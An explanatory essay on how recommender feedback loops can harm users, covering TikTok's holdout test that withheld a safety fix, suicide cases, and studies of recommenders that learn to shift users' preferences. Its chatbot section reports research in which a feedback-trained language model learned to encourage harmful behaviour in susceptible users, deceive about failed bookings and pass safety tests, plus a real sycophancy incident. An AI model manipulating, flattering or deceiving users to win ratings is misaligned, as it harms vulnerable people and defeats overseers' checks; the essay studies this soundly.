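Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, died by suicide in February 2022. In March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked TikTok about the case, its staff reconstructed what his account had received and wrote a 14-page internal review. A court has sealed the review, but Bloomberg reported its contents on 4 August 2026. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises them.

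TikTok's staff examined the 7,563 videos from Nasca's last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. An account in the audit by Jamie and colleagues scrolled through 280 videos in a whole week. The staff found that 73% of the 7,563 videos (about 5,500) had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rules, and that almost 10% (about 750) broke TikTok's rules.

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to interrupt repetitive runs of potentially harmful content. It withheld the change from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on app use. TikTok calls this use of a holdout group a "backtest". *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok randomly selected Nasca's account for the group on 25 January 2022, within a month of his death. The review states that the measures against filter bubbles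 "did not take effect on this user by design". It describes the decision as a balance between safety and the company's ability to measure effects on daily active users and other core figures.

TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and that it invests in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. It described the test as a routine check of whether safety changes worked, and said it has since refined how it runs such tests. According to Bloomberg, a former TikTok safety employee agreed that such tests are common but thought this one included far too many people and should have excluded minors and dangerous content. Separately, a New York lawsuit alleges that TikTok ran "placebo" experiments on young people who tried to turn on a safety feature, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools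 on teens in engagement experiments* (2026).

A company needs some kind of comparison to learn whether a safety measure works, but TikTok did not need 15 million people for this one. With 1.5 million, it could have measured the share of users who open the app on a given day to within about 0.1 percentage points. The review recommended including under 1% of users and keeping each user in the group for at most seven days, instead of six months or a year.

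The review provides unusually detailed evidence about exposure, but it cannot show what would have happened with the safeguard on. The 73% figure covers a broad category that includes suicide awareness and sadness over break-ups as well as accounts of despair. Bloomberg's report gives no matching figure for other 16-year-olds, who presumably also see many videos about break-ups. The holdout does not explain the roughly 750 videos that broke TikTok's rules, because moderation should have stopped those for every account.

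According to the review, many of Nasca's searches concerned sports and comedy, but he also searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness. TikTok's staff thought these searches had probably prompted the system to recommend more content on those themes. He may have searched for the songs because he was in a low mood or simply because he liked the artists. His family knew of no mental-health problems. TikTok told Congress in May 2023 that it did not believe use of its platform had caused any suicides.

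The experiment could provide better evidence than any single account. Because TikTok chose the 10% at random, comparing them with the other 90% would show how the safeguard affected what people saw and how they fared. Bloomberg's report contains no such results. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal requested them in a US Senate letter (2026), along with the number of minors in each group and every measure TikTok used to judge the outcome. If the company recorded only engagement, the experiment will not show the effect on users' health, though it could still show how much the safeguard reduced their exposure.

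### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, and that algorithms had selected some of it without her asking for it.

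The inquest heard that she had saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The 13% covers only posts she deliberately responded to, and many more will have appeared on her screen, so it is not comparable with the 73% in Nasca's case.

A coroner can weigh medical evidence and testimony about one person, which no audit does. But "more than minimal" is a low threshold, and meeting it does not mean she would have lived if she had not seen the posts. The finding also covers only one death, so it cannot show how often such content has this effect.

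### Support in the same feed

Many people with these illnesses also value what they find online. *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, a summary from Loughborough University, describes interviews with 31 British adults who had current or past eating disorders. They found support and recovery content on TikTok and Instagram, but said they also kept seeing weight-loss and beauty posts, even when they had gone looking for help. Young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* found TikTok posts helpful when they came from people with eating disorders who had full lives outside the illness. They objected to fitness posts from accounts that claimed to be about recovery. They also said that after they watched a single video, they got one after another like it.

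Researchers who sort the videos themselves find a similar mixture. Public Health Post's *Community vs Discord* reports on a study that identified four themes in TikTok videos about eating disorders: encouragement of the illness, personal experience, recovery and social support. De Marco, Polizzotto and colleagues conclude that TikTok amplifies stories of recovery while harmful content persists, although they think some of their comparisons included too few videos to detect a difference.

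Videos about recovering from an eating disorder and videos that promote one share words, hashtags and viewers, so a recommender that learns from shared audiences could give them similar vectors and have trouble telling them apart. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a 2026 study, tested whether the two kinds of video appear together in the feeds of people with eating disorders. In what appears to be a summary of its results, the medical site Omnicuris reports that people who got more recovery videos also tended to get more harmful ones, and that the correlation was strong. The study found no evidence that recovery videos reduced symptoms over the month it covered, but people who are more seriously ill may look for more of these videos, which could hide a benefit.

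This makes a simple ban on the topic unattractive. If a platform stopped recommending anything about eating disorders, some patients would lose the posts they find most useful, and their feeds would still include gym videos and diet advice that do not mention illness.

### Why the average effects are small

Large surveys find only weak links between screen use and well-being. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed data on 355,358 adolescents and found a negative association, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. This is good evidence against the claim that screens make most teenagers unhappy, but much weaker evidence about recommenders, because the surveys covered many kinds of technology and did not record what anyone had watched.

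The person-to-person variation in the feedback-loop models also appears in real data. In *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week and collected more than 2,000 answers. After browsing social media, 46% of the teenagers tended to feel better, 44% felt neither better nor worse, and 10% felt worse. That 10% is only about six people, so the proportion among teenagers in general could easily be half or twice as large. The study also measured momentary changes in mood, not illness.

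Time spent on an app may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the study by Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, people with eating disorders found it harder to stop using TikTok and compared their appearance with others' more often than people without them, but the time the two groups spent on the app did not differ significantly. If the researchers had recorded only hours, they would have found no link between TikTok and eating disorders in these 91 people and missed the fourfold difference in dieting videos.

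## Could a recommender learn to change its users?

A feed can strengthen people's interests as a side effect of choosing each item purely for its chance of a click, as in the DeepMind model. Researchers call this kind of recommender myopic because it optimises only the next response. A long-horizon recommender optimises the total response over many future steps, so it can also benefit from showing an item that gets a poor response now but makes the user easier to engage later.

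Engineers can build long-horizon recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which software takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. If r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on, the total is usually:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. At 0, the system is myopic, meaning it considers only the immediate reward. At 0.9, all future steps together count nine times as much as the present one, and at 0.99 they count 99 times as much.

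Suppose an item has a click probability 30 percentage points below that of the best alternative, but seeing it makes the user permanently more likely to click on later items. A myopic system will never choose it. With γ at 0.9, choosing it increases the expected discounted total of clicks if it raises later click probabilities by more than 3.3 points. With γ at 0.99, a rise of just over 0.3 points is enough, because the system gives more weight to later clicks.

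The calculation gives the same result whether the user has discovered a hobby or become more anxious, so the system can cause harm without anyone intending it. Some preferences are also easier to serve than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a platform may have more content for some tastes, and that strong preferences can produce more engagement than mild ones.

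The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this concern in 2019, in his book *Human Compatible* and in a public talk. According to the summary in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), he warned that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose items partly for their long-term influence on the user, and so alter the user's interests and beliefs. This is a stronger claim than saying that systems optimising only for immediate reward change people by accident, because here the system would have learned to produce the change.

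To tell the two apart, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing a system's choices with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. By their definition, the system is exploiting its influence if the choices differ in any situation. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a myopic system that only adapted to a changed user could also choose differently. A clearer sign would be a recommendation that lowers engagement now, reveals nothing useful about the user, and raises engagement later only because it changes the user.

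### When a change in training reveals an incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that keeping a recommender myopic can fail as a safeguard. They consider a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it predicts better, or because its users have become easier to predict. They call the second case auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's incoming data that the system's own behaviour causes.

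A recommender's audience may change because individual users' interests change or because some users leave. For example, a site that promotes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, and its predictions will then look more accurate because the remaining readers are more alike. A system can also change its own data in desirable ways. A collision warning system, for instance, receives data with fewer crashes because it prevents them, as intended.

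Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than chance. They tested this with a game in which a system either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers the score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next, which represents giving up some engagement now to get a more rewarding user later. A system that always cooperates scores 0 a round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The researchers set γ, the weight given to future rewards, to 0, so the systems should have learned to defect.

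With ordinary training, the systems almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their settings. Many systems now learned to cooperate, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent. The reward had not changed, but copies that happened to cooperate benefited later from having done so, which made them more likely to be selected.

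Even without this selection, a common algorithm called Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The algorithm usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the round before as well. It therefore credited its current choice with points that came from the previous one.

The team also simulated a news site where showing an article always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and where readers returned more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and changed readers' interests faster and further. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change only if accuracy was above 60%. Because the researchers built the shifts in interest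 into the simulation, the experiment shows that a training method can enlarge them, but not how readily real readers change.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the systems among several copies of the environment so that one system's investment benefits the next system to arrive. It greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well on the news site.

Platforms select between versions in a similar way when they test changes on groups of users. Each person normally stays with one version throughout the test. A version that made its users easier to engage would therefore show higher engagement, even if every model involved predicted only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study such tests, but their result suggests that the length of the test can matter as well as the time horizon set in the software.

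### Showing people what they dislike

Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose paper first circulated in 2021, studied a recommender explicitly designed to optimise over the long term. They use the term "user tampering" for manipulating users' opinions through recommendations to raise long-term engagement. In their causal diagram, one arrow runs from a recommendation to the user's interests and another from those interests to later clicks. If both arrows exist, changing the user's interests can increase the system's reward. A capable algorithm could learn to do this, although it may not.

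To test whether a recommender would learn to change its users, researchers simulated one that offers each user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

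The system used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action in each situation. For left-leaning users, it learned a strategy with three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the posts, it offered mostly centrist and left-wing ones, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it offered mainly right-wing posts, although the user seldom clicked on them.
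3. In the second half, it offered mainly left-wing posts to a user who was now keener on them.

It learned the reverse for right-leaning users. Centrists got mostly centrist posts, because the simulation gave the system no way to polarise them. The same stages appeared when the researchers tested the system on types of user that were not in its training.

Giving up some clicks early can produce more clicks overall. If the system always offered left-wing posts to the strong left user and the user didn't change, the expected total would be 30 × 0.4, or 12 clicks. Suppose instead that ten right-wing posts were enough to bring the user to the 75% maximum. Those ten posts would get about one click and the remaining 20 would get 15, for a total of about 16.

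However, a crude alternative strategy earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first third of the posts and then keeping to the one with the best average response. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer that good results did not require manipulation, yet training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the random posts would come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident.

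The simulation also made manipulation easy to discover. It had only three kinds of post and 30 steps, and its simulated users responded to the posts in a fixed way. A real recommender would have to find a useful sequence among millions of items while its users' interests were also changing because of work, friends and the news.

One possible remedy is to reward the system according to a model of what the user liked earlier, so that it would gain no reward from changing the user. But if someone became interested in politics on their own, the model would be outdated, and the recommender would keep withholding political articles they now wanted. A better remedy has to distinguish changes the recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway.

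### Induced and natural shifts

Carroll and colleagues try to make this distinction before a platform deploys a new recommender. They train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to infer how users' preferences change, then use it to simulate how the same users would respond to the new system. They call the changes that a recommender causes "induced preference shifts."

For comparison, the researchers define natural preference shifts as the changes that would occur if users received random recommendations, which are meant to approximate life without a recommender. They then score the items users choose against three sets of preferences: users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. If the items score well only against the first set, the recommender may be engaging users by changing their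 preferences.

In their simulation, users' preferences were directions on a circle and began near 130 degrees. The researchers made users with preferences around 80 and 270 degrees choose more consistently, so these users were easier to engage. Users also tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, a rule taken from an economic theory of how people choose their tastes. A long-horizon policy (the rule a system uses to select items) drove most users into one region. A myopic policy moved them the same way, but less strongly.

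| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised policies optimised all three scores instead of engagement alone. On the sum of those scores, the unpenalised long-horizon policy did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon policy. Under the unpenalised long-horizon policy, users chose items that they valued highly at the time but would have considered worthless when they started.

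The percentages depend on giving the three scores equal weight. The penalty also reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but the penalised long-horizon policy obtained 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one and 8% less than the myopic one. A company that compared the three only by engagement would choose the unpenalised long-horizon policy, which changed users most.

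A real platform would not have access to its users' true preferences. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the policies using only their learned model of users. The true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the model overrated some harmful behaviour. It estimated a sum of 8.91 for the unpenalised long-horizon policy in the table, instead of the true 6.33, though it still ranked that policy well below the penalised one.

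The method also depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. If the platform wrongly assumes that people always choose what they value, it will mistake a compulsion for a preference here too. For someone who joins during a depression, the initial preferences may be part of the problem, and a penalty for moving away from them could discourage helpful recommendations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their approach will penalise some harmless changes. They also say they designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would lead the recommender to exploit its incentive to manipulate users.

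### What real recommenders optimise

Outside simulations, the concern applies only to systems whose measure of success includes users' later behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, notes that companies commonly train recommenders on short-term measures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that real-world uses of reinforcement learning are rare in the areas it covers, which include recommendation, and that few are well documented.

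The survey describes two well-known examples. Facebook used Q-learning to decide whether to send some notifications, because sending one can affect activity much later. YouTube described a reinforcement learning system in 2019, but it was one of several candidate generators, not the ranking model. One improvement to it raised watch time by 0.85%. According to the survey, YouTube's paper did not isolate any benefit from shaping users' later behaviour, so the gain may have come from nominating a better range of videos.

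The method was also limited in how well it could learn long plans from old records. It corrected for which videos earlier systems had tended to choose, but not for how often the new system would bring users into a given situation or for the choices that would follow. If earlier systems had never tried a sequence of videos, the records could not be used to learn what reward it would bring.

More recent systems vary widely in how far ahead they optimize. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Pinterest, describes a system that uses Q-learning over a single session. In a live test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. The team trained it on simulated users whose responses came from Pinterest's existing prediction model. These users' recent actions could affect what they did next, but their underlying interests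 stayed fixed within the session. The system could therefore learn to exploit short-term effects, such as a greater readiness to watch a third sad video after watching two, but not a change in taste that would increase viewing the following month.

A system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has the longest horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats every encounter between a user and a creator as a step in a relationship that may progress from clicking to following to sending paid gifts. The encounters can be far apart, and the relationship has no fixed end. The system ranks the creator higher or lower for that user according to the expected value of all the pair's future interactions.

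Kuaishou tested it on the live-streaming feed of its app Kwai from July to October 2024, with more than 20 million users in the treatment group. Revenue rose by 38.64%, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%), while the number of people sending gifts each week rose by 5.37%. If all the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about 32% more. Some givers may have been glad to support creators they found, and others may have later regretted the spending, but revenue figures can't separate the two groups. In a later test on the short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

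Several companies pursue long-term goals without reinforcement learning, which they consider costly or unstable. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese shopping app Taobao ranks videos partly by how much it predicts the user will watch the same creator over seven days. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users per group, of ranking posts partly by whether people would save them and return to them within a day or a week.

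Pinterest has since gone further by crediting a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it during the session. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They call a run from one post to related ones a "rabbit hole" and found that going deeper was associated with returning to the site sooner. Pinterest now uses these rewards in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications.

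A recommender can have an incentive to change its users even without reinforcement learning. A model trained to predict later engagement will give an item a higher score if the item increases engagement by changing the user. Unlike the system in the polarisation experiment, such a model does not plan a sequence of recommendations. But each time engineers retrain it on new records, it can build on changes in users that its earlier recommendations caused.

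Some of these companies openly aim to develop new interests or habits. After Wang and colleagues doubled the training weight of posts that people engaged with outside their established interests, the share of weekly Pinterest users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. *Impatient Bandits* describes a "stickiness" model that forecasts how strong a listening habit a recommendation will create. Helping a cook discover gardening is hardly manipulation, but a habit the person wanted to break could also score high for strength.

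These tests neither show nor rule out that any of the systems learned to manipulate its users. The reported gains in engagement, return visits, followers and revenue could all come from better matching without any change in users' tastes, as in the sleep-reminder experiment. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. To measure this, a platform would need to compare what people want under myopic and long-horizon versions of its recommender.

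### Chatbots that learn from users' ratings

A chatbot can also learn from its users' responses, for instance when a company trains it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot could learn this way. They started with a small chatbot that its makers had trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies.

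In one scenario, people told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. The researchers divided them into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and everyone else, who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage the harmful behaviour, while advising the others appropriately. It still singled out the susceptible users when the information did not describe them as gullible.

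Personalisation makes such a small minority worth exploiting. Suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. Giving it to everyone would reduce the average rating by 0.96 points, but giving it only to the susceptible 2% would raise the average by 0.02. A recommender that chooses separately for each user can gain in the same way.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change in the chatbot. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, and could make the chatbot look safer on the tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a scenario where the booking tool failed, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that it had made the booking and learned to talk users out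 of travelling.

These results support a different concern from Russell's, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and the chatbot mostly learned to exploit an existing susceptibility. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiments also involved no real users. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions, but those evaluators were not vulnerable people seeking advice.

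A milder version of the problem has reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In a trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's account does not establish whether susceptible people got more flattery than others.

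## What weakens the loop?

Platforms can weaken the feedback loop by using better signals, changing how the system learns from its logs, limiting what it shows, or giving users tools to correct their own feeds. Asking people what they like is not automatically safer than watching what they do, since OpenAI's problem with chatbot flattery came partly from ratings that users gave deliberately.

### Asking for better signals

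Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a one-day workshop with 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. The group discussed two main alternatives to engagement signals. A quality measure scores an item on a trait such as informativeness or toxicity, and the score is the same for every viewer. An item-level survey asks a user about one post, for example, "Is this post worth your time?"

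Few people see such a survey, so platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would answer and add its prediction to the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms already used item-level surveys. Suppose a formula gives 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing, as X's did in August 2026, plus 0.2 times the probability that the viewer would call the video worth their time. The predictions below are invented.

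| Video | Predicted viewing | Probability of "worth my time" | Score from viewing alone | Score with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 seconds | 20% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| B | 25 seconds | 60% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The survey term, with a weight of 0.2, puts B ahead of A. With any weight below 0.15, A would have stayed ahead, so a platform can add a survey to its formula and hardly change the feed.

The predictions of users' survey answers are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can improve billions of rankings on average and still be a poor guide to what one person wants. Several platforms said that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others. If most of the people who answered a survey about dieting videos were healthy,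 the model may predict the wrong answer for someone with an eating disorder.

Surveys can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said at a workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

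The evidence is better on how quality measures affect engagement. They can reduce it at first and increase it later. After YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook found the opposite pattern when it removed some quality measures for a random group of users. After a month, those users viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

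A score that is the same for every viewer cannot solve the problem Firullo described, because a good smoothie recipe gets a high score whether the viewer is a keen cook or has anorexia. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to focus on the people most at risk, a change to YouTube's recommender described in 2021. It aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users with the most exposure to it, as well as the average across all users.

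Platforms could also ignore engagement and show posts in chronological order, but this reduces use far more. In the 2020 election experiments, it cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Moehring and colleagues add that chronological feeds reward accounts for posting constantly, as spammers do. They recommend that platforms optimise minors' feeds for long-term value by default, and use a non-personalised feed only if the platforms know too little about what that value is.

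### Correcting the training data

Better signals do not remove the bias that comes from the system choosing what users see. A recommender that mostly shows sad videos will mostly collect data about sad videos, whether it measures viewing time or survey answers.

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, propose a correction that estimates what the data would have looked like if the system had recommended items at random. Its basic step is to give each observation a weight during training:

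weight = 1 ÷ probability that the system would make that recommendation

The less likely the system was to recommend an item, the more weight a response to that item gets. If the chance was 50%, the response gets a weight of 2, and if it was 5%, the response gets a weight of 20.

In the invented example, sad videos grew from 10% to 86.5% of the feed in ten updates. Suppose they make up 10% of the catalogue, so random recommendations would also be 10% sad. The correction would multiply the viewing time of each sad video by 0.10 ÷ 0.865, or about 0.12, and that of every other video by 0.90 ÷ 0.135, or about 6.7. Sad videos would then account for 14% of the corrected viewing time, the same as at the start, and their share of the next feed would fall back to 14%.

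The basic formula fails when the system has no chance of recommending an item, because the weight would be infinite. This is common, since many services never recommend the same item to someone twice. Krauth and colleagues instead use data from times when the system could still have recommended the item. This assumes the user would have responded the same way at any time, which rules out preference drift, though they say the method could work with a model of changing tastes.

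The correction was tested only in simulations. On a benchmark from an earlier paper, it reduced the average squared error of the predictions by 9%, from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reached 1.90. The new correction made different users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but more alike in another simulation. A system that learned from randomly chosen items also made recommendations more alike there, so the feedback loop was probably not the cause. The tests did not measure engagement, and the commercial cost remains unknown.

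The correction also does not change what longer watching indicates. In the example, the user still gets a larger share of sad videos than the catalogue has, because they watch each one for longer than other videos. If they do so because they are depressed, the correction makes the system's measurement of the depression's effect more accurate.

A system can also get less biased data through exploration, which means showing some items despite a low or uncertain predicted score. Krauth and colleagues point out that recommending everything at random would break the loop completely but make the recommendations unacceptably poor. Platforms can limit this loss of quality by exploring with only a small part of the feed.

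Exploration can backfire because it can reveal users' vulnerabilities as well as their interests. Suppose 1% of the videos in a catalogue are about dieting, and someone recovering from an eating disorder has not seen any of them on a new account. If the system picks 12 videos at random in each session, the chance of at least one dieting video is 11% in a single session and 70% over ten. If the person lingers on that video, the ordinary ranking will show them more. Something similar may have happened in the sleep-reminder experiment, where the system seems to have learned about its users from a week of extra recommendations, and late-night viewing rose. A platform can leave sensitive themes out of its random choices, but only if it can recognise them.

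### Capping a theme

A platform can also limit how much its estimate of the user shapes the feed, without changing the estimate itself. TikTok uses "dispersion" to mean spreading out videos on the same theme so that they do not fill the feed. The safeguard missing from Chase Nasca's account was meant to interrupt runs of similar videos.

In the invented example, a 20% cap on sad videos' share of the feed would take effect after two updates. From then on, sad videos would make up 20% of the feed and 27% of viewing time. Without the cap, they would make up 91% of viewing time by the tenth update. The cap therefore limits their share of the data the system learns from, as well as their share of the feed.

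How well a cap on each theme works depends on how the platform defines a theme. If heartbreak, loneliness and self-doubt each had a separate cap of 20%, sad videos could still fill 60% of the feed. A rule against showing two sad videos in a row would still allow sad videos to fill half the feed.

A cap does not necessarily reduce engagement. In a three-week experiment, Facebook sharply lowered the scores of videos with borderline nudity, rather than capping them, and people's interactions rose by up to 2%. This is limited evidence about sad videos, because people may be less willing to replace those with something else.

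A cap on sad videos can also remove supportive ones. Suppose 40 of the next 100 videos concern mental health, half of them harmful and half supportive, and the platform wants to remove 20 of the 40. Choosing at random would remove about 10 harmful videos and 10 supportive ones. A classifier that catches 65% of the harmful videos but wrongly flags 35% of the supportive ones would remove 13 harmful videos and 7 supportive ones.

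| Method | Harmful videos left | Supportive videos left |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 20 |
| Remove 20 at random | 10 | 10 |
| Remove the 20 that the classifier flags | 7 | 13 |

Even this mediocre classifier does better than a blunt cap on both counts, but it still removes about a third of the supportive videos. That loss may matter most to someone who has nobody to talk to offline. A platform could exempt creators whom the user follows or searches for, but this would preserve all the communities the user chose, including harmful ones.

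### Moving posts down the feed

Reranking is gentler than removal because users can still reach a post by scrolling. Piccardi and colleagues tested it on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Americans who installed a browser extension. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts to other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order.

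Moving flagged posts down the feed reduced participants' exposure to them by 91% and made participants feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer. Adding flagged posts raised exposure by only 23% but made participants feel 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts reported about five points less anger and four points less sadness on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so the change in mood was probably brief.

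Accounts differ on whether showing people fewer flagged posts reduced their engagement. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although people who saw fewer flagged posts liked posts slightly less often. The study appeared in Science in 2025, and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants who saw fewer of these posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. The Decoder calls the reduction slight, but large platforms' own tests can detect even very small drops in engagement.

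The experiment altered what people saw, but its results do not show whether X then recommended fewer hostile posts. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026), in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, looked for this kind of change on YouTube. They gave each automated account a history of about 100 videos. Depending on the account, none, a quarter or half of these were harmful, meaning hateful, sexual or physically harmful. Then, in each of 30 rounds, software collected YouTube's recommendations and altered the list, and the account chose a video, usually from near the top.

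The software altered the lists in one of two ways. Downranking put the videos most likely to be harmful last, and replacement swapped flagged videos for random harmless ones. Each combination of method, history and YouTube page had 1,000 accounts. The table shows the percentage-point change in the harmful share of YouTube's homepage recommendations from the start to the thirtieth round, measured before the software altered them.

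| Harmful share of starting history | No intervention | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

Downranking changed which videos the accounts played, and this improved YouTube's later recommendations without YouTube's help. Replacement worked less well, even though it removed every flagged video. Li and colleagues suspect that the random substitutes added noise to the accounts' histories and made the recommendations less predictable.

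The improvement was modest. Across all conditions, harmful videos made up 4.16% of the final recommendations with an intervention and 4.70% without one. In the suggestions beside videos, where under 1% were harmful to begin with, neither method significantly changed the trend over the 30 rounds, but downranking reduced the total number of harmful suggestions. None of the three types of harm changed significantly on its own. The same classifier was used to select which videos to move and to measure the results, so any harmful videos it missed were neither selected nor counted as harmful.

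Harmful recommendations were probably easier to reduce for these accounts than they would be for real users. The accounts did not look for harmful videos, which may explain why the share of harmful videos fell without any intervention for accounts that started with the worst histories. A person who wants such a video can scroll down to it, and watching it would lead YouTube to recommend more.

### Buttons, resets and time limits

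Controls such as "not interested" let users contradict what the system has inferred from their viewing. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of their users used ranking controls other than the follow button. Defaults matter much more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when it was on by default.

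Feedback that users rarely give can still help other users. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dismiss a post, and used the predictions to help rank posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that this reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10% and improved answers to the "worth your time" survey by 3.3%.

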